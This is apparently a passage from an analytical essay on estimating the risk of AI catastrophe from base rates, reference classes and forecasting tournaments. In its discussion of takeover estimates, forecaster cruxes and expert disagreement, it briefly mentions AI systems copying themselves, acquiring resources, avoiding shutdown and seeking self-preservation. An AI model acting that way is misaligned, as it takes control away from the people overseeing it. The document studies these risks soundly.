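| Doomsday predictions | No | Yes, though nobody seems to have done it | Yes | For extinction, yes; for mass death, it depends how one scores near misses |
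| Hazardous industries | For accidents, yes; for a struggle for control, no | Yes | Yes | Fairly |
| General-purpose technologies | Partly | Hardly, since the label follows success | A few dozen at most | Doubtful |
| More capable species | Yes, if intelligence is what brings control | No, everyone knows how it ended | One, or very few | No: chimpanzees and mice change the answer |

Hazardous industries are the best reference class, but only for accidents. The comparison with a more capable species addresses Hinton's main fear most directly, but it is the weakest reference class. This is partly unavoidable, because the more closely a class resembles an unprecedented event, the fewer members it can have. A forecaster could reasonably take a rate for AI accidents from hazardous industries. The species comparison is more useful as an argument about how loss of control might happen than as a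 source of rates. People can test that argument by checking whether AI systems resist correction and whether their developers can reliably shape what they pursue.

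## Estimates of AI catastrophe built from base rates

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and estimated how often each class had ended in something like extinction or takeover. He knew of no earlier attempt to do this. He called the work rough and warned readers not to treat it as the final word.

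His estimates of the chance of human extinction within fifty years of AGI's arrival were:

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Highest estimate in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% | 0.056% |
| Past inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| More capable species | 6.7% | 0.5% | 67% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | 0.06% | 58.5% |
| AI incidents so far | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0.10% |
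| Weighted average of the classes | 3.75% | 0.03% | |

The class of known threats includes asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. Freitas-Groff expects their rates to be too low for AI, because a system pursuing goals could be better than an accident at killing everyone. The class of product defects covers cars, drugs and meat. Its highest figure is the share of car models recalled within fifty years, which has little to do with extinction, and he gives the class little weight.

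His averages imply weights of about 54 percent for the species class, 38 percent for the known threats, and 3 percent for each of the other three. The species class therefore supplies about 95 percent of the 3.75 percent average, so anyone who finds the species comparison unconvincing has little reason to accept the total.

### Dividing by the number of apes

About half of the species of very large animals died out after humans reached them, between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago. If AGI is to people what people were to mammoths, the base rate is 50 percent. But Freitas-Groff wanted the rate for intelligent species in general, and as far as he knew, no other ape had driven anything to extinction. He therefore divided 50 percent by the eight species of great ape and got 6.25 percent. Dividing by the 450 species of primate instead gave 0.11 percent.

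All three estimates use the same fossils, but the highest is 450 times the lowest. Counting genera (groups of related species) gives other estimates. Two-thirds of the genera of large animals died out. Dividing that share among four genera of great ape gives 16.8 percent, and dividing it among 72 genera of primate gives 0.9 percent.

Dividing by eight assumes that AGI has a one-in-eight chance of resembling humans and a seven-in-eight chance of resembling an ape that never threatened anyone. That is hard to defend for a system that is superhuman by definition. But using the undivided 50 percent means relying on a reference class with one member. The 6.25 percent figure is an average of one species that wiped out half of the large animals and seven that wiped out none.

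The estimate also depends on which species are counted. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tabulates mammal extinctions by weight and region. Of species weighing more than a tonne, 79 percent died out, compared with 36 percent of those between 50 and 150 kilograms, which is roughly human size. Australasia lost 67 percent of its species, while sub-Saharan Africa and Arabia lost 5 percent, perhaps because African animals had evolved alongside humans. People have not evolved alongside AI, so the Australasian figure may be the better guide. But people are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, which makes a species harder to wipe out.

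Freitas-Groff also had to decide how fast AGI would act. He gave half the weight to the assumption that it would act as slowly as a biological species, which makes the rates taken from humans zero for the first fifty years. He gave the other half to the assumption that it would do as much computation in those fifty years as all human brains have done in history. His summary puts the average at 6.69 percent, but his detailed section puts it at 8.24 percent, so the estimate is not precise to two decimal places.

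### Two ways of averaging

The choice of average alone moves Freitas-Groff's total from about 4 percent to 0.03 percent, a factor of more than a hundred. An arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by how many there are. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root. With two estimates, 10 percent and 0.001 percent, the arithmetic mean is about 5 percent and the geometric mean is 0.1 percent. (He averages odds rather than probabilities, which makes almost no difference for numbers this small.)

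The arithmetic mean is the right one if the weights express how likely each class is to be the correct guide. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.001 percent should estimate the overall risk at about 5 percent. Forecasters often prefer the geometric mean for combining several people's guesses about the same thing, because one wild guess then distorts the result less. Freitas-Groff's classes are rival models of AGI rather than several people's guesses, which favours the arithmetic mean.

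The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because one very low estimate can greatly lower it. Leaving out the known threats and keeping the other weights in proportion would raise the arithmetic mean from 3.75 to about 6 percent, but the geometric mean from 0.03 to about 0.5 percent, roughly fifteen times as high.

In Freitas-Groff's row for AI incidents, the geometric mean is higher than the arithmetic mean because of how he handled zeros. He fitted twelve curves to the record of deaths and other serious harm from AI, and nine of them gave a zero chance of eight billion deaths. The arithmetic mean includes those zeros, but a single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so for that mean he replaced each one with the smallest positive estimate in the same group. The geometric mean is also higher than the stated maximum, which is impossible for an average. The stated maximum matches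 the one in his ten-year table, but the highest yearly estimate adds up to about 0.5 percent over fifty years, so he probably copied the wrong figure. Even with the right maximum, the row wouldn't be trustworthy, because none of the twelve curves passed a test of fit.

His estimates of takeover measure the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control. For the share after fifty years, he reports an arithmetic mean of 16 percent and a geometric mean of 26 percent. The 26 percent looks like a mistake, because his other geometric means are 0.8 percent after ten years and 3.3 percent in the long run. The arithmetic mean still supports his conclusion that AGI is more likely to control much of the world than to cause extinction. But some of the underlying figures describe how much work machines could do, and people could remain in charge of those machines.

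### Estimating a rate from zero events

No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero however many inventions one counts. To get a nonzero estimate, Freitas-Groff used a standard Bayesian method, which begins with a prior that spreads belief over the possible values of the unknown rate, *p*.

A convenient family of priors is the Beta distribution, which has two settings, *a* and *b*. It gives each value of *p* a weight in proportion to

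*p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1)

and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If each invention independently causes extinction with probability *p*, the chance that *n* inventions all pass without extinction is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Multiplying the prior by that chance, as Bayes' rule requires, gives

*p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* + *n* − 1)

This is another Beta distribution, with *b* + *n* in place of *b*, so its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Freitas-Groff set both *a* and *b* to 0.5, a common default known as the Jeffreys prior. The estimate is then 0.5/(*n* + 1).

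Pierre-Simon Laplace's older rule starts from a flat prior, in which every value of *p* is equally likely, so *a* and *b* are both 1 and the estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). The 3/*n* limit for uneventful test runs uses no prior. It is approximately the highest rate at which *n* trials would still have a 5 percent chance of passing without the event, found by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Freitas-Groff used a Wikipedia timeline to count inventions in several ways. His results correspond to about 81 inventions when he included every one for which he could imagine a story ending in something like extinction, and to about 7 under a stricter definition.

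| Method | 7 inventions | 81 inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior, 0.5/(*n* + 1) | 6.25% | 0.61% |
| Laplace's rule, 1/(*n* + 2) | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| 95 percent upper limit, 3/*n* | 43% (exactly, 35%) | 3.7% (exactly, 3.6%) |

The estimate varies about tenfold depending on how many past inventions are counted as dangerous. Counting fewer gives a smaller *n* and a higher estimate for the next dangerous invention, so a sceptic who thinks hardly any past invention was dangerous will perversely get a higher estimate than someone who sees danger in every new machine.

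The prior matters even more. Setting *a* and *b* to 0.5 is like having already seen one invention cause half an extinction, and Laplace's rule is like having seen two inventions, one of which killed everyone. Suppose a second person sets *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.99, so her estimate starts at 1 percent instead of 50 percent. It falls to 0.125 percent after 7 safe inventions and 0.012 percent after 81. Both figures are a fiftieth of Freitas-Groff's, and the ratio stays the same however many safe inventions follow, because each one lowers both people's estimates in the same proportion.

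Freitas-Groff acknowledges that these estimates depend heavily on the prior. He thinks the 3.9 percent estimate should perhaps be an upper limit, since it leaves out everything else people know, including how long humanity has lasted. The trials also aren't really finished, since nuclear weapons count as a safe invention only because they have not yet caused extinction.

An upper limit from a short record is easy to misread as an estimate. An unsigned note at the end of Steinhardt's draft applies the 3/*n* rule to the thirteen months after Google released its PaLM language model. Nobody had been wiped out in that time, so the upper limit on the chance of destruction in the next month was 3/13, or 23 percent. The writer offered this as higher than anyone would believe on their most depressed day. The limit is that high because thirteen months is too short a record to rule much out.

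### How much humanity's survival shows

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humanity has survived to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. If the yearly rate of extinction is *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too. Counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers this probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

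As with failed forecasts of extinction, only survivors can look back on this record. The astronomer Milan Ćirković and the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had already used a simple model of it to conclude that people tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. A hypothetical set of 2,000 planets shows how the effect works. Half have a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe, the other half have a 5 percent chance, and a catastrophe on any of them kills everyone nine times out of ten.

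| | Dangerous planets | Safe planets |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 500 | 950 |
| Catastrophe with survivors | 50 | 5 |
| Catastrophe without survivors | 450 | 45 |

Catastrophes struck half of the dangerous planets. But only 550 of those planets still have inhabitants, and 50 of the 550, or 9 percent, have had a catastrophe. Inhabitants who estimated the risk from these 550 planets would put it at 9 percent instead of 50 percent, and the error would be larger if the catastrophes were deadlier.

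Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning neglects a base rate. The table illustrates the point. Of the planets that still have inhabitants, 955 are safe and 550 are dangerous, so being alive at all favours the safe kind by 1.74 to 1. Finding no catastrophe in the record adds a further ratio of only 1.09, because nearly all inhabited planets of either kind have a clean record. The two ratios multiply to 1.9. A statistician who had never heard of the anthropic shadow would use the same ratio, since a planet avoids catastrophe 95 percent of the time if it is safe and 50 percent if it is dangerous. *Against Anthropic Shadow* similarly concludes that the naive approach is "probably ok after all", though it allows for a high chance of having missed something, because many intelligent people accept the effect.

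In this example, a clean record is weak evidence of safety unless people may count their own existence as evidence that their planet is safe, which would remove the anthropic shadow. A captain who survives ten crossings of a mined bay can reason this way about the bay.

The limit on the natural extinction rate roughly holds under either view. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recalculated it without treating the existence of observers as evidence. They assumed that humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. If the extinction rate had been high, the few populations that passed this step would mostly have passed it early. For example, with an extinction expected every 1,000 years, a typical population that passed the step would have a history of about 1,000 years, rather than humanity's 200,000. In their basic model, the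 correction less than doubles the limit, however slowly observers tend to develop.

The correction can be much larger if intelligence needs a long and nearly fixed time to develop, because then every observer looks back on a long history whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a nearly fixed time implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing seems to vary widely.

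They also looked for signs that humanity had been lucky to survive. The Toba eruption, the closest precedent for extinction that Yudkowsky cites, may not have been a close call. Human communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great ape species show no sign of a population collapse at the time.

None of this sets an upper limit on the risk from AI, because the record covers only dangers that early humans also faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right and one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times the most cautious limit Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set on natural risk.

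### Eleven catastrophes since 1500

Lesser catastrophes have happened often enough to give a base rate. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the published version of his draft, Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and picked out the events that killed at least 1 percent of the world's population in less than a decade. He found 17, of which 11 began after 1500: six famines, three epidemics and the two world wars. The events since 1500 give a rate of about 2 percent a year.

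Steinhardt found only six such events in the 1,700 or so years before 1500. He starts from 1500 because he thinks the earlier records are incomplete, but a lower true rate in those centuries would also explain the small count. The absence of such events since 1945 is weak evidence that the rate has fallen again. At 2 percent a year, there would still be about an 18 percent chance of 81 years without one.

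Steinhardt puts the chance of an event that kills 10 percent of humanity at 0.2 percent a year, or about 5 percent over 25 years. He read this rate off a curve he had fitted to smaller events. Only two events on his list passed the 10 percent threshold, the Black Death (27 percent) and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian (15 percent). The worst since 1500, the Second World War, killed about 3 percent. Two simpler methods give about half his rate, which is good agreement for this subject. Two events in two thousand years is 0.1 percent a year, and the Jeffreys formula gives the same figure when applied to the five centuries since 1500, which had no such event.

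The denominator is open to question even here. Steinhardt considers measuring time in doublings of the world economy instead of years. The economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the nineteen centuries before, so if catastrophes occurred at a constant rate per doubling, there should now be many times more of them per decade. He doesn't see that increase in the data, though he would like a fuller analysis.

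These rates cover all causes, and no technology appears on the list as the direct cause of a catastrophe, so they provide background for judging AI rather than a rate for it. To estimate the risk from AI, Steinhardt looks at what the causes have in common. Apart from large natural events, they are mostly organisms that copy themselves faster than their victims can adapt, such as viruses, or organised groups of people seeking land or power. AI systems can copy themselves, and developers can probably train them to cooperate in very large groups. Largely for that reason, he adds 10 percentage points for AI to his 5 percent. The 10 points are his judgement rather than a count of past events.

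### Extending a curve to extinction

Steinhardt's curve is a power law, in which the frequency of an event falls by a fixed proportion each time its size increases tenfold. The exponent determines how fast the frequency falls. Steinhardt's exponent is 1, so events ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. With an exponent of 2, they would be a hundred times as rare.

The draft contains evidence for both. The main text uses an exponent of 1, while the leftover notes look at a shorter list of events, with about five killing between 1 and 2 percent of humanity and one killing 4 percent, and suggest an exponent of about 2. Both curves can start from the same observed rate, but they soon part:

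| Exponent | Deaths of 1% or more | Deaths of 10% or more | Deaths of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50 years | 1 in 500 years | 1 in 5,000 years |
| 1.5 | 1 in 50 years | 1 in 1,600 years | 1 in 50,000 years |
| 2 | 1 in 50 years | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 500,000 years |

Changing the exponent from 1 to 2 makes extinction a hundred times rarer without changing the rate of the events people have observed most often. With an exponent of 2, it is somewhat surprising that two plagues in two thousand years killed more than 10 percent of people, but there are too few events to rule that exponent out.

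The exponent of 1 fails in the other direction. At 1 in 5,000 a year, humanity should have died out about forty times in the past 200,000 years, and the rate is nearly three times the upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues regard as almost certain. The curve must bend somewhere between the Black Death and extinction, unless the world has recently become far more dangerous. Steinhardt doesn't extend it that far, and he found that it also fails for small disasters. Events that kill 0.1 percent of humanity are less than half as common as it predicts, so either records of them are missing or the true curve has a different shape.

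Freitas-Groff's estimates from AI incidents depend on which distribution he fits to them. He had at most a few dozen fatal incidents, and probably fewer than ten. A normal distribution (the bell curve) gave a zero chance that AI would kill eight billion people in a year. A power law gave a chance between 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 9,600, depending on which harms he counted. He calls this fitting a square peg into a round hole. The highest estimate among his known threats, for biological terrorism, also comes from a power law, which researchers extended from small attacks to the death of everyone.

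*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* reports that fitting 111 types of curve to past deaths from war and terrorism had given "astronomically low" yearly chances of extinction. It then fits power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years of conflict, because the estimate depends partly on where the tail of the curve is taken to begin.

Statisticians who work on extreme events know these difficulties well. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that their methods rely on a small part of the data, because only the most extreme observations are of much use for estimating still more extreme ones. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) describes a study of large marine insurance losses in which the estimated tail index (1 divided by the exponent) ranged from 0.8 to 1.1. For a loss a hundred times as large as those on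 record, the frequencies implied by the two ends of that range differ by a factor of about five. Insurers have far more data on ships than anyone has on AI disasters, and they can check their estimates against the next year's losses.

Even a perfect fit to small accidents would help predict large ones only if the same process produced both. AI weather models that learn from past data do worse than physical models at forecasting record-breaking weather, because the physics still holds when the weather exceeds anything on record. A driverless car hitting a pedestrian differs in kind as well as scale from an AI system deliberately disabling a country's hospitals.

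### Later work

Nobody seems to have repeated Freitas-Groff's exercise on the same scale since 2023. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs the risk of extinction against faster economic growth, states that there are no precedents "or even close analogies" from which to estimate the risk. Instead, it sets out illustrative scenarios and examines how high a probability of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the growth. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that most work on catastrophic risks from AI remains qualitative.

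More detailed descriptions of how a catastrophe might happen have not solved the problem either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores the pathways by which AI could bring down civilisation, but states that these scores can't be converted into a probability without a separate statistical model, with its own evidence and a stated event, setting and period. The paper also distinguishes the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that humanity never recovers from one.

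In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) gives another reason for doubt, the optimizer's curse. When people estimate several risks with random errors and pick the one with the highest estimate, they tend to pick one they have overestimated. Suppose ten risks are equally small and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The highest estimate will then typically be about thirty times too high.

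The size of the correction depends on the size of the errors, which nobody knows for AI, and the same reasoning casts doubt even on a risk that really is the largest. But the curse also applies to reference classes. Someone who chooses Freitas-Groff's species class because its number is the most alarming will probably end up with an estimate that is too high, while choosing the known threats because 0.005 percent is the most reassuring will probably give one that is too low.

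## How experts and forecasters weigh base rates

Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe come from asking people rather than counting past events. The most thorough attempt to collect such estimates was the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the source of the 3 percent and 0.38 percent estimates of extinction. Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing, which shows how much they used base rates. Some of their shorter-term forecasts can also now be checked against what happened.

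### The 2022 tournament

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the Good Judgment Project, and his colleagues recruited participants through a public call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. They planned to put superforecasters in teams with specialists in AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued about them and revised them over four stages. Each team then wrote up its members' main arguments.

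Participants could earn money for good forecasts and prizes for good explanations, but the organisers could not reward accuracy on a question about 2100 within a few months. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and earned more for coming closer. The hope is that trying to predict other people's careful estimates will lead participants to make careful estimates themselves.

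In a few tests on questions with checkable answers, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring. But it also rewards people for knowing their own group. Superforecasters scored higher than experts in the tournament only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had discussed forecasts with one another for years. In both groups, people with higher scores gave lower risk estimates, but their scores could reflect better judgement or just better knowledge of what superforecasters think.

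The participants gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

At least a quarter of the AI experts gave a lower probability than the median superforecaster. The experts' estimates also varied widely, with the upper quartile 48 times the lower one.

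Several things could have pushed the experts' figures up. Across all fields, 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a leading danger, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. The background reading on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5 percent, so participants may have stayed close to that number. Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how people are asked. In a parallel survey of the public, the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the organisers changed the wording. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

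### What the forecasters wrote

The teams mixed experts with superforecasters, so their write-ups show what people with high and low estimates relied on, but not how experts and superforecasters differed in what they relied on. Superforecasters gave most of the low estimates.

People with low estimates of extinction risk mostly made the inside-view argument that an AI would find it very hard to kill everyone. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors, and one team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in tribes without outside contact. Another team thought an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than people have to exterminate raccoons.

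Participants did use base rates, but loosely. One team wrote that extinction would be very improbable on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", a phrase that means little without a reference class. Some participants made a more usable argument from past AI forecasts, noting that AI had missed predicted dates before and that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's bold claims hadn't come true. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that many of the others suspected recent progress was the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Their reference class was past predictions of an AI breakthrough, most of which had failed.

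People with high estimates relied on the speed of recent progress and on specific scenarios, such as an engineered disease or an AI that removes oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding. They also cited single precedents. One team used the supply-chain problems during Covid-19 to argue that an AI in control of logistics could do great harm. Another imagined a successor to Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear equipment, launching nuclear weapons on a public holiday. Tversky and Kahneman thought people turn to constructed stories like these when an event has no close precedent.

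In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor read these explanations and concluded that the forecasters were speculating much as anyone else does. That seems right about extinction, because the point about raccoons required no special knowledge of AI or forecasting, and none of the arguments quoted here yields a probability.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that discussion over four months did not materially change either side's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because nobody would be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. McCluskey also blamed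 the format, because participants had to spread their attention over 59 questions.

### Two starting points

The institute then ran a study with a smaller group, on AI alone. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of discussion in spring 2023 between eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts, suggested by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between the two groups is not evidence about opinion in general.

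The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the median worried participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had said. The two groups remained far apart even though both could summarise each other's arguments well and the median sceptic had put in 80 hours of work.

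The two groups started from different base rates. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the arrival of a more intelligent species, which has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals that humans wiped out. The sceptics' reference class is huge, but hardly any of its members involved something more capable than people. The worried group's class has very few independent cases.

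This helps explain why the groups expected new evidence to narrow their disagreement so little. They searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, the independent evaluator, or a similar body would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent.

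Bayes' rule shows why the sceptics' share of that was so small. By Karger's account, the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1 percent chance, and it would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. That is a likelihood ratio of about 10, which is strong evidence. But they were 99 percent sure the finding wouldn't come, and its absence would lower their estimate only to about 0.09 percent. So a sceptic can be open to evidence and still expect their estimate to barely change.

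The gap between the sceptics and the worried group also depends on which outcome they are asked about and over what period. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which excludes a future in which many people survive under permanent AI control. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population, the median sceptic gave 30 percent and the median worried participant 40 percent. Both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90 percent. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worried participant expected it in 2045.

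### The forecasts that have come due

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
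|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each row is evidence for the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters', with a likelihood ratio between 2.2 and 3.7. The four ratios multiply to about 65, but that figure assumes the results are independent, and the same advance in language models lay behind most of them. They should count as closer to one event, which would favour the experts by perhaps 3 or 4 to 1.

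Over the 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. On all these questions the experts expected faster change in their own field than superforecasters did. They were closer to the truth about AI and further from it about climate technology.

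Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a program that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A crude outside view is hard to beat on such questions. But predicting no change would have worked poorly for AI's test scores, which rose faster than either group expected.

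The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risks, whether from AI or other dangers. It had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust.

### What an error about progress implies

Superforecasters have since changed their minds about the pace of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports their answers from April and May. The AGI question was about a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree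 before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Those dates are forecasts of the panel's opinion, so a member who expects the others to be slow to admit that AGI has arrived should give a later date than they would for AGI itself. The institute had already revised an earlier report on the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, because of an error involving a question framed this way. The revision followed criticism that included a detailed post by titotal.

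The panel may also have been too cautious about the near term. METR estimates the length of tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, close to the forecast with more than seven months left in the year. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks several individual forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, who pushed their dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026.

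The institute also asked the panel, in effect, to weight reference classes, using a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would be like electricity by 2040, 24 percent that it would be like agriculture and 11 percent that it would be like the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave 34, 23 and 8.5 percent. These estimates measure importance, not harm, but both groups now give real weight to the class that worries Hinton.

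How much should a mistake about progress change an estimate of extinction? The tournament's closing survey gives a way to work this out, because it also asked for the chance of extinction if AGI arrived by 2070:

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| From any cause, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The figures without a condition differ from the tournament's main results because they cover only the people who answered this survey. A superforecaster with these median answers who became certain that AGI will arrive by 2070 should raise her estimate from 0.225 to 1 percent, more than fourfold. An expert who became equally certain should go from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' estimate is about nine times the superforecasters' without the condition and still six times with it, so disagreement over timing explains only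 a small part of the gap. Most of the gap comes from disagreement over what would happen after AGI arrived, which no benchmark has tested.

If a superforecaster's low estimate of extinction rests on the belief that AI is usually overhyped, or that the world changes slowly, and that belief has just led to bad forecasts about AI, she should rely on it less. How much less is a matter of judgement, since the same belief led to good forecasts about hydrogen. The experts' better forecasts about AI don't confirm their 3 percent estimate of extinction risk either, because someone can correctly predict that AI will win a gold medal in mathematics and still be wrong about whether it will cause extinction.

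### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool, like other software, that its owners can switch off. The other saw future AI as an agent, more like a species, that would come to protect itself. These views are close to the reference classes of new technologies and more capable species, so an expert's choice of comparison seems to go together with a set of other beliefs.

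The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Field concludes that clearer explanations of such ideas would help, but this assumes that unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern, and people who are already worried also read more about AI safety. The sample is also weak, because only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers, who made up 9 percent of the sample, came from a fellowship programme to which Field belonged. According to Field's summary, only 21 percent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but the results imply that at least 37 percent knew something about it.

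*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released December 2025) used language models to extract the arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. It paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for where each pair first diverged. Of these root disagreements, 40 percent concerned causes and effects, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent facts, and 11 percent values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but the models sorted the disagreements into types. Podcast guests may also have reasons that they don't state.

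One pair in the study disagreed directly about precedent. LeCun argued that technological breakthroughs have always led people to develop countermeasures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that an existential disaster gives no second chance. Koçak and colleagues class this as a dispute over facts, but the two men could agree on every past case and still disagree. Spam filters and antivirus software improved because people survived the first attacks, so these precedents show what happens after harms that people can recover from. LeCun needs a further argument that people could recover from the first serious failure of AI.

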